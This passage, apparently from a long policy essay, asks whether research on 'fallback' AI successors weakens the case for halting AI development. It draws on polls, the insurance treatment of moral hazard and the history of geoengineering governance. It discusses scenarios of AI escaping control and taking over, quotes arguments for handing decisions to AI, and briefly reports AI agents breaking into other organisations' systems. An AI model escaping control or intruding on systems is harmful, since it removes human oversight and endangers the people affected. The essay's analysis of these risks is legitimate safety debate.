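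- Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, found that between 55% and 77% of American adults, depending on the poll, thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.
- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

Opinion is less settled in continental Europe. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, describes a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave neutral answers or didn't know whether AI was good. Dessewffy concludes that people want rules rather than bans. A backlash in Europe might therefore produce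 regulation that lets companies keep building more capable AI.

None of these polls shows that talk of AI rule caused the opposition. Most Americans already wanted AI to slow down when Hendrix's article appeared in mid-October, before Teslo's first essay and the Axios story. They had other reasons, too. Castro reports a survey in which 57% opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. To measure the effect of the dispute, a pollster would have to ask two comparable groups the same questions after telling only one of them about it.

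YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* is slightly more relevant, because it found that worry had risen after a week of warnings about AI's risks. But hearing that AI might be dangerous is different from hearing that somebody is planning for its rule.

Anecdotal evidence also suggests that talk of replacement provokes people. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces Musk's October post about the bootloader, which had 5.6 million views and 2,600 replies. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios in November that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". By 1 December, TIME had published *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*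 (Marshall, 2026), an opinion piece on the transfer of decisions from humans to machines.

Some AI leaders told Mills privately that talk of handover frustrated them because they feared it was fuelling a public and political backlash. Like the climate delegates who expected geoengineering to weaken emission cuts, they were guessing how others would react. They also had a commercial reason to want less of this talk, whether or not it was changing many minds.

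### Changes in words and changes in practice

The clearest result of the dispute is that executives distanced themselves from handover, but there is little sign that they changed what they were building. Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their own successors, but The Straits Times points out that he didn't say where to set them. He also repeated that it would not be safe for Claude to build new frontier models fully autonomously. 凤凰网 notes that Anthropic had taken that position publicly at the start of November, so it can't have been a response to the Axios story.

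Meanwhile, Anthropic was automating more of its own work. It said in June that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into its codebase. In its stock market filing, it put the figure for September at over 90% and said that each new version of Claude directly accelerates development of the next. These figures predate the worst of the dispute, so they don't reflect the company's response to it, but they show how much automation it would have to give up to make the denial true in practice.

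Amodei made much the same complaint about his rivals, accusing them of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they talked about human control while selling products that automated tasks just as his did. If he was right, a company can respond to a backlash against handover by changing its slogans.

In the ten days between the Axios story and Williams's reply, reporters named no release that a company had delayed because of the dispute, but that is too short a time to rule out a later effect. New reporting rules would be one sign of such an effect. Mowshowitz describes a proposal by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, for companies to tell the government how much of their AI development they have automated. These reports would let officials see a handover inside a company, whatever its chief executive said.

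The accidents of 2026 seem to have influenced executives more than the essays did. Hendrix links Amodei's September call for a slower pace to incidents in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems. The Trump administration still rejected a slowdown, although most Americans were telling pollsters they wanted one. Alarm was already common and had not changed policy. More alarm would help only if it made people care enough to vote on the issue, or if it reached officials who had so far ignored it.

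### Anger at safety advocates

A backlash can also hurt the people who want a halt. In September, soon after Amodei and others called for AI to slow down, Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, attacked effective altruists in The Free Press. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) accused them of trying to restrict Americans' access to the century's most important technology. He compared them to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard and claimed that, despite their differences, they all want to keep control of the future away from his readers.

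Sankar and Williams both object to people who would take control away from the public, but they draw opposite conclusions. Williams wants humanists to lead the effort to stop the AI industry because effective altruists are too close to it. Sankar wants readers to distrust the warnings about AI. Ball's remark about AI safety circles could support either conclusion, since a listener could use it to treat everyone who warns about AI as secretly wanting AI to rule.

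Amodei described an earlier version of this problem when he blamed the backlash on the least careful advocates of 2023 and 2024. He criticised their alarmism, while Sankar criticised what he saw as a hidden wish for control, but in both cases anger at some advocates made it harder for others to be heard.

The loss of trust could outweigh the gain in public demand. A halt probably needs voters who want it and experts whom officials trust to help design and check it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a halt is proportional to both public demand and the experts' influence. If a backlash raises demand by 10% and lowers the experts' influence by 15%, a 10% chance of a halt becomes 10% × 1.10 × 0.85 = 9.35%, a drop of 0.65 percentage points. Planning could still be worthwhile in the starting case, where the limit on this drop is 2.4 points, but not if a successor is worth little and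 the limit is 0.23 points.

Fallback planners would be easy targets for this kind of attack. Sankar could quote a paper on what makes a good AI ruler as proof that safety researchers never meant people to stay in charge. The author could truthfully reply that she opposes AI rule, but the Axios dispute suggests many readers would not believe her, especially if she worked for an AI company.

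## Ways to plan that would do less harm to a halt

A fallback planner who worries that people will cite her work as an argument against a halt can change how she plans instead of giving up planning. The alleged harms come from particular features of a plan. It may comfort developers, for example, or look like surrender to colleagues, and she can try to remove one feature without changing the other. Insurers have long dealt with clients who take too much comfort in their coverage, so their methods are a good place to start.

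### What insurers do about moral hazard

With a deductible, the policyholder pays the first part of any loss, say the first $500. With coinsurance, he pays a fixed share of the whole loss. Insurers also monitor clients, for instance by inspecting a factory's sprinklers before setting the premium, and exclude some losses, such as fires the owner starts on purpose.

Deductibles and coinsurance reduce moral hazard because the policyholder can still be made to pay after a loss. Nobody could collect from a developer after AIs had taken over. The developer would lose their own life or freedom, but that is a tiny share of the total loss, and they already faced that risk before anyone started planning.

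The nearest counterpart is to charge developers in advance, for example with a tax on dangerous training runs. A small charge would be enough to cancel the effect of fallback planning. In the earlier example, better successors raised the risk a developer would tolerate from 21.1% to 21.6%. If building also cost the developer 0.005, on the scale where success is worth 1, that figure would return to 21.1%. But only governments could impose such a charge, and planners can't count on them to.

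Monitoring, as insurers use it, would only partly work for AI companies. An insurer who finds broken sprinklers can cancel the policy. Outsiders could inspect an AI company too, but planners have no policy to cancel if they find it careless. If planners discover how to make AIs less spiteful, they should want the most careless company to use the method, because its AI is the most likely to escape control and withholding the method would endanger everyone else on Earth.

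Insurance exclusions carry over better to planning, as limits on what planners claim. A planner can't stop a reckless developer from benefiting if his AI turns out to be kind, but she can remove some of the false comfort by saying publicly that nobody has yet built an AI that would make an acceptable ruler.

### Supporting a halt in public

A planner's public support for a halt reassures her colleagues more when it requires some sacrifice from her. Suppose the researcher in the earlier case, who has a 75% chance of having given up on a halt, signs an open letter calling for one. If 80% of hopeful planners would sign but only 20% of those who have given up would, the chance that she has given up falls to 43%. If signing is so easy that 70% of those who have given up would sign, the chance falls only to 72%.

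Planners who support a halt would probably be more convincing if they signed a letter that annoys future employers than if they added a polite sentence to the end of a paper, which is easy to do. Amodei's denial that he supports handover also took little effort, and it did not convince Williams.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, explains that Scott Alexander wants people to work for a global pause but also prepares for not getting one, which he thinks is the likely outcome. He prepares mainly by trying to get AI companies to take alignment seriously, not by asking which rogue AI would be best. Supporters of a rival strategy, which he calls "SURA" ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), urge companies and countries to stop building even if their rivals continue, and urge worried employees to quit. Alexander thinks this strategy ruins the chances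 of a good outcome if there is no pause.

Mowshowitz agrees that a pause is unlikely, but expects reasonable versions of the strategy to help whether or not one happens. Their disagreement shows that two people can both support a halt and still disagree about whether an engineer should resign to help bring it about. A planner who wants critics to believe her should therefore say which tactics she supports, even if this loses her some friends at AI companies.

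### Plans that apply only if a halt has failed

Planners could also say that their plans apply only if a halt has failed. An official still deciding whether to back a halt would then have no plan to rely on. But researchers would have to do the work before anyone knew whether a halt had failed, so the condition can restrict only how people use the results.

It also matters who decides that a halt has failed. Supporters of solar geoengineering often present it as a way to limit the damage if warming passes 1.5°C, the Paris climate agreement's more ambitious limit. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberately intervening in the climate. According to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), the United Nations now acknowledges that the 1.5°C limit is out of reach. The scientist whose programme organised the meeting called Trump's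 second election a nail in the coffin.

Opponents of geoengineering draw the opposite lesson from failure. In November a UN climate conference in Antalya ended without agreement on its main decision. University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) quotes Aarti Gupta, a professor of environmental governance, who said this should make people more wary of using "inevitable" overshoot to promote geoengineering. *Statements of Public Agencies*, a page kept by campaigners against geoengineering, records that the German Environment Agency rejects the technology even as a future emergency option.

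If a plan for AI successors takes effect only when a halt has failed, people who already want successors can treat each setback as proof of failure. This would be easy to do because no setback is final while governments can still impose a halt. A treaty they reject in 2026 might pass in 2028 after an accident. Planners can avoid this problem by making their plans depend on an actual loss of control rather than on failed talks or a gloomy forecast.

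### Keeping the work outside AI companies

If researchers do the work at universities or charities, a company can't so easily present it as part of its own safety programme, and readers have less reason to suspect that the researchers are defending their employer. Readers may also find it hard to know what company staff believe. AI Frontiers gives the example of Michael Druggan, who announced that he no longer worked at xAI, Musk's AI company, because of his posts about AI. He had recently expressed accelerationist views. Others with unpopular opinions may decide to keep quiet.

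The drawback of working outside the companies is that they train the most capable models and choose the data. Finnveden suspected that early training shapes a model's character more than later adjustments do, and outsiders can study early training only on smaller models, whose behaviour may not carry over to larger ones. Planners who stay out of the companies entirely may threaten a halt less but also achieve very little.

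Companies could train the models while outsiders choose the tests and publish the results, which would keep more of the benefit. The outsiders would need the right to publish bad results. Otherwise, companies could use their names without accepting their findings.

### Publishing tests that current AIs fail

A company that wants to call its model benign can use published criteria for a good successor to support the claim. But planners can embarrass that company if they use the same criteria mainly to rule models out. Bentham's Bulldog, who wants an eventual handover, writes that current AIs lack consistent and stable preferences, so they fail one of his six tests. He would also wait for AIs to show immense cognitive superiority before giving them most decisions.

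A failed test can be much more informative than a passed one. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a model that passed the test had only a 14% chance of being good. But the test failed 5 good models and 665 bad ones, so a model that failed had less than a 1% chance of being good. Planners could publish the failures and refuse to certify any model that passes.

However, such tests go out of date. Companies want AIs with stable preferences because customers dislike erratic assistants, so a future model may well pass. Anyone who had objected to AI rule only because models were erratic would then have no argument left. Planners should therefore say in advance that passing is necessary but not sufficient, and keep some tests private so that companies can't train for them.

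### Working quietly

Secret planning wouldn't discourage anyone if it stayed secret, but its discovery could do more harm than planning openly. Suppose that open planning lowers the chance of a halt by one percentage point, while the discovery of secret planning would lower it by four. Secrecy then does less harm only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. Because the field is so small, the secret would be hardest to keep from the colleagues whose discouragement matters most.

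Rayner, Heyward and colleagues (2013) warn in *The Oxford Principles*, an article on governing geoengineering research, that lost public trust is hard to restore. They want researchers to disclose their plans and publish all results, including negative ones. Researchers who studied AI successors in secret couldn't publish the failures that might make an overconfident developer more cautious.

Researchers could also take a milder version of working quietly and publish everything without seeking attention. A technical paper on spite in small models, with a dull title and no press release, would reach the engineers who could use it but very few voters. Nobody could later accuse its author of hiding it. It would still reach other safety researchers, so it would do little to prevent the discouragement that critics fear.

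### Work that helps whether or not control is lost

Making AIs less spiteful is useful even if humans stay in charge. A spiteful assistant could do a lot of damage while following orders, for instance if a company let it negotiate with rivals. The work would still be of some use after a halt, because people would probably keep the AI systems they already had. A researcher can honestly call this ordinary safety work, and her colleagues have little reason to infer she has lost hope.

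Even a small benefit of this kind means planning can reduce the chance of a halt by more and still break even. Suppose the work adds 0.005 to the value of the future whether or not control is lost. In the starting case, the gain from planning rises from 0.0225 to 0.0275, and the break-even reduction in the chance of a halt rises from 2.4 percentage points to 3.0.

This approach leaves out some of the more distinctive questions about successors, such as whether an AI would trade with distant civilisations or what it ought to do with other galaxies, because they matter very little while humans can still correct the AI. Planners who drop these questions lose whatever they might have learned from them, but they also stop producing the material successionists would most like to quote.

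The approach does less to reduce moral hazard, because making AIs less spiteful can still lead a developer to tolerate more risk. Well-behaved models are also easier to sell, so the work could bring AI companies more money if it succeeds. A planner who chooses this work mainly to protect a halt should check whether it speeds up the companies she wants to stop.

### Rules or refusal in solar geoengineering

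Researchers have spent much longer arguing over how to study solar geoengineering without weakening efforts to cut emissions. In 2009 a group of British academics sent a parliamentary committee five principles, which became known as the Oxford Principles:

- Regulate geoengineering as a public good.
- Let the public take part in decisions.
- Disclose research plans and publish the results.
- Have independent bodies assess the impacts.
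- Set up governance before any deployment.

Rayner and colleagues proposed to apply these principles through "stage gates". Before each step, from computer models to outdoor trials, researchers would explain how they meant to follow them, and reviewers could refuse permission. A British project called SPICE, which planned to test equipment for spraying particles into the atmosphere, went through such a review. The organisers postponed the test to consult more people, and later cancelled it for other reasons.

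The British government endorsed the principles in 2010, and other scientific bodies wrote their own versions. Erbach's (2026) briefing for the European Parliament, *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification*, cites the Royal Society's view that people broadly agree on the principles but have not settled how to put them into practice. Researchers still apply them project by project. In March 2026 four organisations launched a voluntary platform for governing the research. *Geoengineering gets a road map* (2026) reports that the platform will work closely with ARIA, a British government agency that is spending £56.8 million on research into cooling the climate.

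In 2022 another group of academics called for governments to agree not to use solar geoengineering at all. More than 600 academics now support the proposal. Wewerinke-Singh, Bruggink and colleagues (2026), in *Precaution Means Non-Use*, list what governments would promise: no public funding for developing the technology, no outdoor experiments, no patents, no deployment, and no support for making it an accepted policy option in international bodies. Research on the atmosphere and climate would continue. They argue that better models can't settle who would control the planet's temperature, and that consulting people doesn't give them the power to refuse.

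This campaign has won over many governments. Erbach reports that all 54 African countries reaffirmed their support for a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering in July 2025, and that Germany funds no research on the technology. But no such agreement exists. Nobody submitted a resolution on it at the UN Environment Assembly that December, although African countries began talks on the sidelines, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (December'2025)*. In May 2026 the UN Environment Programme concluded that solar geoengineering was not currently a viable response to climate change, but still favoured more research under international oversight.

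Meanwhile, private companies were already developing the technology. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American startup, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particles and a system for spreading them. Another company, Make Sunsets, obtained an American patent two months later. The Oxford group had wanted a presumption against exclusive private control, and the non-use campaigners wanted no patents. Hiar reported in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (September 2026) that American and European policymakers were considering the technology but weren't ready to say so publicly.

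Nobody knows which response has protected emission cuts better. Erbach finds no evidence that the prospect of geoengineering is driving the rise in emissions, so there may have been little harm for either to prevent. Both have mostly influenced people who were already cautious. Safeguards for AI fallback planning would have the same weakness, because they would restrain the planners but not a company that describes its product as a worthy heir to humanity.

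Critics of fallback planning could borrow the campaigners' distinction between studying the climate and developing the technology. They could oppose funding for research into which AI ought to rule, but accept research into why some training makes models spiteful. Planners who prefer work that helps whether or not AI development is halted might agree to that, though critics who worry about giving developers any reassurance would still object.

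### Whether caveats survive retelling

The critics' best reply to these safeguards is that people drop disclaimers when they repeat an idea. The June essay by Bentham's Bulldog is subtitled "Once they're aligned, coherent, and well-tested." When Hendrycks summarised it for AI Frontiers in September, he reported the proposal to hand control to reflective AIs but left out the tests. He did keep a caveat from Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher who had written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Hendrycks noted that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by one person, not with democracy.

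Writers also drop caveats when they describe people who oppose a fallback. Heatmap said the non-use campaigners were calling for an end to public funding for scientific research into geoengineering, although the campaigners' demand is about funding for development. These examples show that careful writers can lose a caveat in a single retelling, but they don't show how often this happens.

Caveats could disappear quickly as a paper's claims are retold. If each retelling has a 70% chance of keeping a caveat, only 34% of versions still have it after three retellings, compared with 73% if the chance is 90%. Researchers could estimate the real rate by collecting news stories, posts and speeches about a set of fallback papers and checking which caveats remain.

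An experiment could test whether losing the disclaimer reduces support for a halt. One person would summarise a fallback plan for a second, who would summarise it for a third, and so on. In some chains, the original plan would have a disclaimer in its last paragraph. In others, the plan's main claim would be the warning, such as "no current AI would make an acceptable ruler", which is much harder to leave out of a summary. The researchers would then ask the last reader in each chain how strongly they support a halt, and compare the answers with those of people who had read nothing. If support falls only in the chains that lost the disclaimer, planners should put the warning in the main claim. If it falls just as much where the warning survived, better wording won't help.
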